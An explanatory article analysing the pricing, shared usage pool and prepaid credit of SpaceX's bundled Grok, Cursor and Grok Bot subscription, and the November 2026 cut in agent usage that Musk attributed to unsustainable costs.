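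A new customer who wants only Cursor and Grok Bot therefore pays $120 more a year than one who signed up in September, but also gets a chatbot plan and X features. SpaceXSI's more modest claim, that the bundle costs about as much as one of the old plans, is fair, since $30 is the average of the three prices.

### One weekly pool instead of separate allowances

Each paid version has one pool of usage that refreshes every week. Chatting with Grok, making images, coding in Cursor and giving jobs to Bots all draw on it, at rates that vary by product and model. Grok's paid plans first moved from daily limits for each product to a shared weekly pool in June, according to SpaceXAI. The company argued then that people often ran out of usage in one product while they still had some left in another.

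The October plan extended the pool to Cursor and Grok Bot, so a Bot's work now reduces both the coding and chatbot allowances on The X Subscription. This ended the separation the companies had offered in August, when a Bot's work was not supposed to reduce either allowance.

Suppose a programmer uses 12% of the weekly pool on coding each weekday, and a routine uses another 10% every night. If the week starts on Monday, 88% of the pool will be gone by the end of Thursday, and the rest will run out on Friday. With separate allowances of the same size, neither the coding nor the routine would have reached its limit.

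The shared pool is better for people who use some products much more than others. The SuperGrok Heavy subscriber who had nearly used up the Grok Bot allowance but barely touched the chatbot one could have put the rest of a shared pool toward Bots. Someone who rarely uses Bots can use nearly all of the pool for coding.

Grok users also no longer have to link their plan to a Cursor account. Cursor tells them "there's nothing to link" on The X Subscription.

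### Prepaid credit instead of on-demand charges

When the pool runs out, subscribers can wait for the weekly reset, move to a larger plan or use prepaid credit. Prepaid credit replaces the on-demand usage that Cursor billed afterwards on its older plans. Cursor charges the same per-token rates for additional use of its own models, and each credit purchase expires after 365 days.

Customers can also turn on Auto Top-up, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a level they choose. A separate monthly limit caps how much credit they can spend, regardless of their balance.

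With Auto Top-up off, an unattended Bot can spend no more than the credit already in the account. This is an improvement on the old system, in which customers learned of charges from the dashboard afterwards. With Auto Top-up on, much of the old risk returns, and the monthly limit is the main protection. Cursor had earlier problems with surprise bills too. Many people ran up substantial charges when it moved away from a plan with 500 requests a month in 2025, according to the programmer Willison (2025), in *5th July 2025*, and Cursor offered refunds for unexpected usage over nearly three weeks.

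The same credit still pays for both Bot use beyond the pool and other companies' models in Cursor, a problem left over from August. A programmer who buys $50 of credit to use Claude could find that a Bot has spent it over the weekend. The monthly limit doesn't prevent this, because it covers both kinds of spending together.

### What other companies' models cost

The included pool covers only the group's own models, Grok and Composer. Premium, Super and Ultra subscribers can still choose models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in Cursor, but they pay list price from the first request.

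On the older Cursor plans, a separate monthly allowance covers some of this use. A reply to Andrea in *Cursor Plan after 1st year* gave the amount as $20 or more on Pro. Cursor removed that figure from its documentation on 24 August (Tech Dev Notes, *Cursor Docs*, 2026) but kept the allowance.

For a programmer who relies on Claude, this matters more than the $10 rise in the monthly price. At July's prices for Claude Opus 4.8, reading 3 million tokens and writing 200,000 costs $20, before any discount for reused text. If the Pro allowance is still about $20, a Pro subscriber can do that much work each month at no extra charge. A Premium subscriber who does the same work pays $50 a month in total.

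The one exception for individuals is Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Auto requests draw on the pool even if Cursor sends them to another company's model. However, when an agent starts a helper agent, the helper may run an outside model while the screen still shows Grok or Composer, and Cursor then charges the outside model's list price.

Subscribers on Premium and above can connect an existing account with a model company to Cursor. The model company then bills them directly, and the work uses neither the pool nor the credit. A Bot's work draws on the pool, presumably even when Grok Bot picks one of Anthropic's models.

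### How much usage does a dollar buy?

SpaceXSI publishes ratios comparing the versions, but not how much work the pool covers. The ratios are enough to compare value. In this table, Premium's usage per dollar is set to 1.

| Version | Price compared with Premium | General usage compared with Premium | General usage per dollar | Grok Bot usage compared with Premium | Grok Bot usage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
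| Plus | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.94 | None | None |
| Premium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Super | 3.33 | 3.75 | 1.13 | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| Ultra | 6.67 | 12.5 | 1.88 | 12 | 1.80 |

The Grok Bot ratios come from SpaceXSI's late November product page. They should match the general ratios because all the products share a pool, but SpaceXSI may have rounded the Grok Bot ones down.

Super gives only slightly more Grok Bot work per dollar than Premium. Ultra gives about 1.8 times as much per dollar as Premium, but only to someone who uses the full allowance. A person who uses less than about 56% of Ultra's allowance gets less work per dollar than a Premium subscriber who uses all of theirs. Anyone who needs less than 29% of Ultra's allowance could do the same work on Super for half the price.

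Such plans commonly offer large discounts on their most expensive tiers. In July 2025, Willison noted that Cursor and Anthropic both offered 20 times the usage of their $20 plans for $200, or twice as much usage per dollar.

Super costs $70 more than Premium, so a Premium subscriber who regularly spends more than $70 a month on extra credit for Bot work would pay less on Super, provided Super's pool covers that work. No version of the subscription includes Claude in Cursor, so credit spent on it doesn't count towards that $70.

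### Do the new plans include more than the old ones?

SpaceXSI promised more usage per dollar than the plans it was replacing, and at least twice as much coding usage with its own models as the comparable Cursor plan. The next table uses that twofold minimum.

| Older plan | Comparable new version | Change in price | Coding usage per dollar, compared with the older plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Pro, $20 | Premium, $30 | 50% more | At least 1.33 times |
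| Cursor Pro+, $60 | Super, $100 | 67% more | At least 1.2 times |
| Cursor Ultra, $200 | Ultra, $200 | None | At least twice |

These figures assume that the customer spends the whole pool on coding, but older plans also include a separate Grok Bot allowance. Someone who uses up a coding allowance of C and a Grok Bot allowance of B does C + B of work, while the new pool is guaranteed to be only 2C. The new pool is therefore certain to cover the same work only if B is no larger than C. Cursor publishes neither amount, but the forum user's figures in August suggested that B was worth about $870 a month on Pro, so B may well be larger than C.

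It is also unclear which allowance SpaceXSI was doubling. Cursor had already doubled the included usage of its own models on Pro, Pro+, Ultra and Teams in July, with no end date, according to a reply in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage*. If "twice as much" refers to the allowance before that increase, the new plans may include no more coding usage than subscribers already had.

### Cheaper seats for teams

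Teams benefited more clearly. They can mix Premium, Super and Ultra seats at the individual prices, and every paid seat includes Grok Bot. Five Premium seats, the cheapest option, cost $150 a month, compared with $200 on Teams Standard. Five individual Premium plans also cost $150, so small firms can no longer save money by buying those instead.

SpaceXSI also advertises three times the coding usage of the older team seats, but this probably can't be exactly right for both kinds of seat. An old Premium seat had five times the allowance of a Standard seat, while a new Super seat has only 3.75 times the allowance of a new Premium seat. If the old ratio applied to coding and the cheaper seat's coding usage tripled, the more expensive seat's is only 2.25 times what it was.

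Cursor charges teams $0.25 per million tokens on top of the list price for most other companies' models. The surcharge also applies to tokens reused from earlier in the job, so an agent that processes 100 million tokens costs an extra $25. Individuals don't pay it. Each team still has one spending limit and now also shares one balance of prepaid credit.

Large companies negotiate their own prices, as before. They can now manage Grok and Cursor together and share one pool across the whole organisation.

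### Keep the old plan or switch?

Existing subscribers don't have to switch. SpaceXSI told them they could keep their "current plan, price, and features", and Cursor still lets them move between legacy plans, for example from Pro to Pro+. If they switch, they get a prorated refund for the old plan but can't go back. SpaceXSI also made limited-time offers to people who switched, which put some pressure on customers to make a permanent decision quickly.

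Someone who has only Cursor Pro and regularly uses Bots or Claude has good reason to keep it. It costs $10 less than Premium and still has separate allowances for Grok Bot and for other companies' models. Someone who pays for both SuperGrok and Cursor Pro would save $20 a month by switching to Premium but would lose those separate allowances.

The choice is harder for Cursor Ultra subscribers because the price is the same. Switching makes sense for those who code mostly with Grok or Composer, but is riskier for those who use up their weekly Grok Bot allowance or use Claude a lot.

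Cursor has given no end date for the legacy plans, but it has withdrawn an old plan before. A customer named Andrea, whose annual subscription to the 500-request plan was due to expire on 22 April, learned on the forum that it would move to the newer credit system at renewal. Customers on that plan also lost it permanently if they upgraded to Pro+ or Ultra, according to a reply in another thread, *Discussion*. The October rules are more generous on upgrades, but they don't guarantee that Cursor Pro will still cost $20 in a few years.

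### Could developers still choose their models freely?

Smith (2026) told developers in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* that SpaceX wanted to be "the single line item" for their coding tool, chatbot and social media account. One bill is convenient for people who use all three, but it also makes leaving harder. Someone who finds a better coding tool would have to keep paying for the bundle or give up their Bots and X features. Willison had made a related point in 2025, when he expected most engineers to be able to justify one $200 plan but not two.

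*Congratulations to the Cursor team!*, which Kilo published when SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor in June, predicted that Cursor's choice of models would start to serve SpaceX's interests as well as developers'. Kilo competes with Cursor and had an obvious interest in saying so, but the October prices do push customers toward choices that serve SpaceX.

On an older Cursor plan, a programmer with both allowances left can send a request to Grok or Claude at no extra charge. On Premium, the Grok request is still covered, but the Claude request costs extra. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost half as much as Grok 4.5 per token read and the same per token written, according to Quartz (2026). A Premium subscriber with usage left in the pool would still pay for Luna and not for Grok.

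SpaceXSI may have chosen this structure mainly to control costs. Cursor has to pay Anthropic or OpenAI when a customer uses their models, but it can run Grok on SpaceX's own computers. It was probably already losing money on its service before the sale. Individuals can still use the outside models at list price. If SpaceXSI had only wanted to drive customers to Grok, it could have removed the other models or charged extra for them.

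## Could the company afford the lower prices?

SpaceX could probably have covered Grok Bot's losses for longer, but by November 2026 it had decided not to cover them in full. In late October, subscribers began running out of weekly usage days early, although their plans cost the same. On 1 November, Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceXSI gave no figures for the cut in usage, but reports from a few users suggest they were getting a third to a half as much work done as before.

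### What happened to the weekly usage?

On Sunday 1 November, an X user called DogecoinNorway asked Musk for a reset after using 100% of the weekly allowance four days before it was due to renew. "Normally I don't even reach 100%," the user wrote, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*. Musk answered 23 minutes later, according to *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”* (송, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Wikitree. He replied with the single sentence about cost and revenue, and didn't mention a reset or a new limit.

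TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) collected similar complaints from other subscribers. One had gone from 56% to 100% of the usage limit in an hour. Another thought the cap had halved, and a third calculated from their own usage that Grok Bot now cost about three times as much. Some hit the limit without giving Grok Bot any heavy tasks.

DogecoinNorway's complaint allows a rough check on those figures. Someone who normally stays within a weekly allowance uses no more than 43% of it in three days. If this user was working at the usual pace, the new allowance was at most 43% of the old one, so each job used at least 2.3 times as large a share of it.

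That is still only a few people, and some may have run out sooner because they had moved to The X Subscription and its shared pool. But when asked about usage running out, Musk gave a reason for it and didn't deny it. TechRadar and TechSpot both took his reply as confirmation that the company had deliberately cut usage, which seems right.

It is much less clear which plans the company cut. TechSpot could not tell whether the change affected only the $30 Premium plan or the more expensive ones too, and the company had not confirmed any changes to particular tiers, according to a Moneycontrol report that 송 cites. It is also unclear whether people on legacy plans lost usage. SpaceXSI didn't mention usage in its October promise to them.

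Subscribers on Reddit complained that nobody had told them about the change in advance. They noticed it on their usage meters and learned the reason from Musk's reply to someone else.

### How the same fee buys less

The effective price of a job is the monthly fee divided by the number of jobs the plan covers. If the seller keeps the fee the same but cuts that number to a fraction *f* of what it was, the effective price rises by a factor of 1/*f*.

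Suppose a $30 plan covers 100 equal jobs a month. The number of jobs is invented, and the cuts below come from users' complaints, not from SpaceXSI.

| Allowance after the cut | Jobs covered per month | Effective price per job |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no cut) | 100 | $0.30 |
| 50% | 50 | $0.60 |
| 43% | 43 | $0.70 |
| 33% | 33 | $0.91 |

Halving the allowance doubles the price of each job for a subscriber who uses all of it. A subscriber who needs only 40 jobs a month still gets them for $30 and loses only spare capacity. An allowance cut is therefore more selective than a price rise, because it affects the subscribers who cost the most to serve.

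A seller can get the same result without changing the allowance, by counting each job more heavily against the pool or sending jobs to a model that uses the pool up faster. Customers who see only a percentage can't easily tell which of these has happened. On The X Subscription, a smaller pool would also leave less room for chatting and coding, but a higher rate for Bots would not. The people who ran out without using agents may have had a smaller pool, but the meter could look the same if a forgotten routine had used it up.

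The ratios SpaceXSI publishes don't show whether it could afford the lower prices, because they only compare one plan with another. If it halved the pool on every plan, Super would still include 3.5 times as much Grok Bot work as Premium.

### "Rug pull"

Many angry subscribers called the change an "indirect rug pull". In cryptocurrency, a rug pull is a scheme whose promoters attract investors and then disappear with the money. The subscribers meant that the company had attracted customers with generous usage and then taken some of it away.

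When one person complained on X, Musk asked whether upgrading to a higher plan would be too expensive. In the example above, a Premium subscriber whose allowance had fallen from 100 jobs to 50 could pay $70 more a month for Super, which would cover 175 jobs if the company had halved its allowance too. The upgrade is reasonable for someone with more work to do, but a person who only wanted the old 100 jobs back would pay more than three times the old fee.

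Prepaid credit for the 50 missing jobs would cost less than moving to Super if each job uses under $1.40 of credit. SpaceXSI bills extra usage by token cost, so whether credit is cheaper depends on the jobs. Unlike credit, Super also gives priority access to models at peak times.

The complaint was weakest from monthly subscribers, who could cancel and lose a few weeks at most. People who had paid a year in advance had a better case, and so did those who had given up an older plan for The X Subscription. SpaceXSI had promised them more usage per dollar, and they could not go back. The new plan was less than three weeks old when Musk wrote the reply. But SpaceXSI had never stated the size of the pool, so these customers would have struggled to prove they were getting less than they had paid for.

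Grok subscribers had seen their limits change before. In May, Musk promised to raise image and video limits after users complained, but in late June some paying SuperGrok users reported that their limits had dropped. SuperGrok Heavy's limit fell from more than 100 videos per reset period early in the year to about 80. These details come from Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, as relayed by 송, and the company has not confirmed them.

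### What other companies did that week

In the same week, three other large sellers of AI subscriptions changed their usage rules or talked about charging by use. 송 took the list from the business site FourWeekMBA.

| Company | Date | Change | Effect on subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28 October | Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a move from charging per seat towards charging for use as well | More customers pay according to use |
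| Anthropic | 30 October | Renamed its $200 Max 20x plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts | Same weekly limit, with more freedom over when to use it |
| OpenAI | 31 October | Announced that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex would share one token-based allowance on Plus, Pro and Business plans from December | Heavy use of one product leaves less for the other |

Anthropic loosened its limits, so not every seller cut back that week. OpenAI's change most resembles what SpaceXSI did in October, when SpaceXSI put its own products into one pool. OpenAI also gave at least a month's notice, as Grok Bot's subscribers had wanted.

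About 74 minutes after Musk's reply, Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, warned people with subsidised AI subscriptions to prepare for a rug pull. Masad didn't name a company, and Replit competes with Cursor, but the subsidies were potentially very large. TechSpot cites a June analysis that found a fully used $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription could be worth $14,000 at the prices OpenAI charges developers, or 70 times the fee. The forum estimate for Cursor Pro in August was about $870 of use a month for $20, or about 43 times the fee.

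Meta had a similar problem with its Muse agent. According to Osmonbekov, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October that Muse was costly to run and that Meta expected to make its use of computing power ten times more efficient within a year. Musk gave investors no such target for Grok Bot.

### Did version 1.0 make up for the cut?

SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) announced that the product was leaving beta and that the company had made Bots more efficient, "reducing the resources required to complete tasks". The Chinese technology site 钛媒体 pointed out in *Grok Bot大升级，AI同事开始抢活干* that the company had published no measurement of the saving, and it found no official figures for speed or success rates either.

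The release date is uncertain, though 11 November is more likely than 2 November. SpaceXSI's announcement is dated 2 November, the day after Musk's reply, which would make the efficiency claim look like an answer to the complaints. But 钛媒体 reported on 12 November that the new version had come out early that morning, Beijing time, when it was still 11 November in the United States. Osmonbekov's article of 3 November doesn't mention a new version, and SpaceXSI updated its guide for administrators on 12 November.

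Subscribers benefit from the efficiency if a Bot needs fewer tokens for a job, since the job should then take less of their weekly usage and leave room for more work. If SpaceXSI instead runs the same tokens on cheaper hardware, the company saves money but the job takes just as much of the weekly usage.

Each job would have to use far fewer tokens to make up for the cut in the allowance. If the allowance had halved, a subscriber could do as much work as before only if each job used 50% fewer tokens. If each job used 20% fewer, the subscriber could do 62.5% of the old amount of work (0.5 divided by 0.8).

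Version 1.0 also gave Bots more to do. They can join video calls, answer questions in the meeting's chat and write up the decisions. A user's main Bot can look for unfinished work and, if the user agrees, take it on. These features could easily use more tokens than the efficiency improvements save. SpaceXSI limited video calls to team and enterprise customers and individuals on Ultra, perhaps partly because of what they cost to run.

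There is no sign that SpaceXSI later gave subscribers a reset, compensation or their old usage back. In late November, its product page still listed Premium, Super and Ultra at their October prices, each with an unspecified amount of weekly usage.

### What SpaceX's results reveal

SpaceX doesn't report Grok Bot's revenue or costs separately. After the second quarter, ICTbusiness' *€24 Billion Awarded to 614 Projects Supporting Critical Tech in Europe* described SpaceX's AI division as including Grok, X, advertising and the leasing of computing power. Cursor joined the group partway through the third quarter.

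| AI division, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| Operating result | $1.26 billion loss | $431 million profit |
| Capital spending | $15.8 billion | $16.4 billion |

Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gives the second-quarter revenue, The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) gives the loss, and ICTbusiness gives the capital spending. The third-quarter figures are from Osmonbekov.

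SpaceX's AI division had just made a profit, which might have covered some losses on Grok Bot, but much of its revenue came from renting computers to other AI companies. In the second quarter, one customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of all SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.5 billion. If all of that was for computing, it made up roughly 60% of the AI division's revenue. If Anthropic paid its full $1.25 billion a month throughout the third quarter, its payments came to $3.75 billion, about half of the division's revenue.

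Cursor probably added around $500 million in revenue in the third quarter, assuming annual revenue of $4 billion and counting only the 48 days after the purchase. The rest, a little over $3 billion, came from Google's lease of data centre capacity, advertising on X, Grok subscriptions and everything else. Outsiders can't work out Grok Bot's share from these figures.

The quarter also probably ended before most of the costs Musk was writing about on 1 November arose. It closed on 30 September, and outside estimates put most of Grok Bot's growth in daily users after 20 September.

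The leases give some idea of how much rent SpaceX gives up to run Grok Bot. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs and some other capacity, so SpaceX earns at most around $3,850 a month per GPU. That equals the monthly fees of 128 Premium subscribers. If all 800,000 paid weekly users were on Premium, they would bring in $24 million a month, equal to the rent on about 6,200 GPUs, or 2% of the number Anthropic uses.

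This is only a rough guide, since some users pay $20 and others $200, and their fees also pay for Cursor, X and the chatbot. The number of GPUs that Grok Bot uses isn't public either. But it wouldn't need a large share of them for the lost rent to exceed those fees. If Grok Bot used 5% as many GPUs as Anthropic rents, SpaceX would give up about $62 million a month in rent to serve customers who paid $24 million.

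SpaceX seems to have had other customers for that capacity. Musk told analysts on 20 October that companies looking for computing power "hounded" SpaceX "relentlessly", and that they were renewing contracts at higher prices. He added that new computing equipment might be able to pay for itself within six months in 2027. SpaceX aimed to divide its capacity equally between its own products and outside customers, but Musk thought Grok Bot might end up using most of the AI division's capacity. The reply about unsustainable costs came twelve days after these remarks.

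SpaceX could therefore afford the lower prices, but it could not rent out the GPUs it used for Grok Bot, and rental prices were rising. Investors were also becoming less patient. TechSpot reported that the Nasdaq 100 had fallen more than 5.8% in October as they questioned how much technology companies were spending on AI.

### Too cheap, too popular or too wasteful?

Three things could have pushed costs above revenue: prices that were too low, heavier use than the company expected, and software that wasted tokens. A simple formula shows how they fit together. Let *n* be the number of jobs a subscriber gives Bots each month, *t* the tokens each job needs, *k* the company's cost per token and *P* the monthly fee. Then:

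cost ÷ revenue = (*n* × *t* × *k*) ÷ *P*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Premium subscriber gives Bots 200 jobs a month, each using 500,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost the company $0.20. The subscriber costs $20 to serve and pays $30, so the ratio of cost to revenue is 0.67. If the subscriber doubles the number of jobs, the cost rises to $40 and the ratio to 1.33. Halving the tokens per job would bring the ratio back to 0.67.

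The formula doesn't include the total number of subscribers. If new customers behave like old ones, growth makes a loss bigger but doesn't change the ratio of cost to revenue. Musk called that ratio unsustainable, so fast growth alone is a poor explanation.

The monthly fee was in line with rivals' starter plans, so the main risk of underpricing came from the amount of work included. On the August estimate, a Cursor Pro subscriber who used the full allowance was profitable only if the work cost the company less than 2.3% of its listed value. If it cost 20%, the average subscriber would have had to use less than about 11% of the allowance for the company to make a profit. These figures count the whole $20 fee as Grok Bot revenue, although it also had to cover Cursor's coding tool. Existing subscribers who started using Bots also added costs without adding revenue, as the bundling example showed.

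But the company designed the allowances itself and could see from August how fast people used them. It then added cheaper plans, and in October it promised more usage per dollar. It may have misjudged the cost, or it may have accepted losses for a few months to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Deliberate losses seem at least as likely, since selling below cost at first is a common way to win customers.

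**Heavier use than expected.** Musk gave evidence for this on the October earnings call, when he linked the rise in weekly use per person to Grok Bot's growing usefulness. The new features in 钛媒体's timeline help explain why. From 2 October, a user's main Bot could suggest work without being asked. Bots got their own email addresses on 11 October and a tool for making reports and dashboards on 22 October. Later that month, people could give their Bot a job by tagging it under a post on X.

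All of these give subscribers more reasons to use a Bot at the same monthly price. DogecoinNorway had not normally reached 100% of the allowance, and the company can afford an allowance like that only while most people leave part of it unused. If average use rose from a fifth of the allowance to two-fifths, the average cost of serving a subscriber would double, even if no one exceeded a limit.

The company knew early that its software was inefficient. On 31 August, days after it added the $20 and $30 plans, Musk promised "automatic token optimization" soon, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026). The very long chats that customers described in *Grok Bot Ultra users* were one source of waste.

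Large teams of Bots can also waste tokens. 钛媒体 described a Reddit user, not a programmer, who had set up 21 Bots as a small media company, including a general manager, four researchers, an editor and a Bot to control costs. On top of the $200 Ultra subscription, the user spent about $180 in one day and $325 over the month. The cost-control Bot could not work out how much each of the others was spending. The user suspected that much of the money went on Bots messaging each other, handing over work and rereading the company rules, and asked whether two or three Bots would do the job better.

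This is an extreme case, and the customer paid for the excess. But SpaceXSI presents Grok Bot as a team of colleagues, which encourages some of the behaviour that makes jobs expensive.

The most likely explanation is that the company set allowances assuming most people would use only a small part of them, then gave people reasons to use more. Wasted tokens made each job more expensive, but the company had known about them since August, so rising use better explains the sudden cut in late October. Figures for jobs per subscriber and tokens per job over those three months would settle the question, but SpaceXSI has published neither.

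A smaller allowance limits how much each subscriber costs the company, whichever explanation is right. It also works immediately, while more efficient software takes months to build. It left the advertised price at $30, which still looked competitive to anyone who had not yet subscribed.
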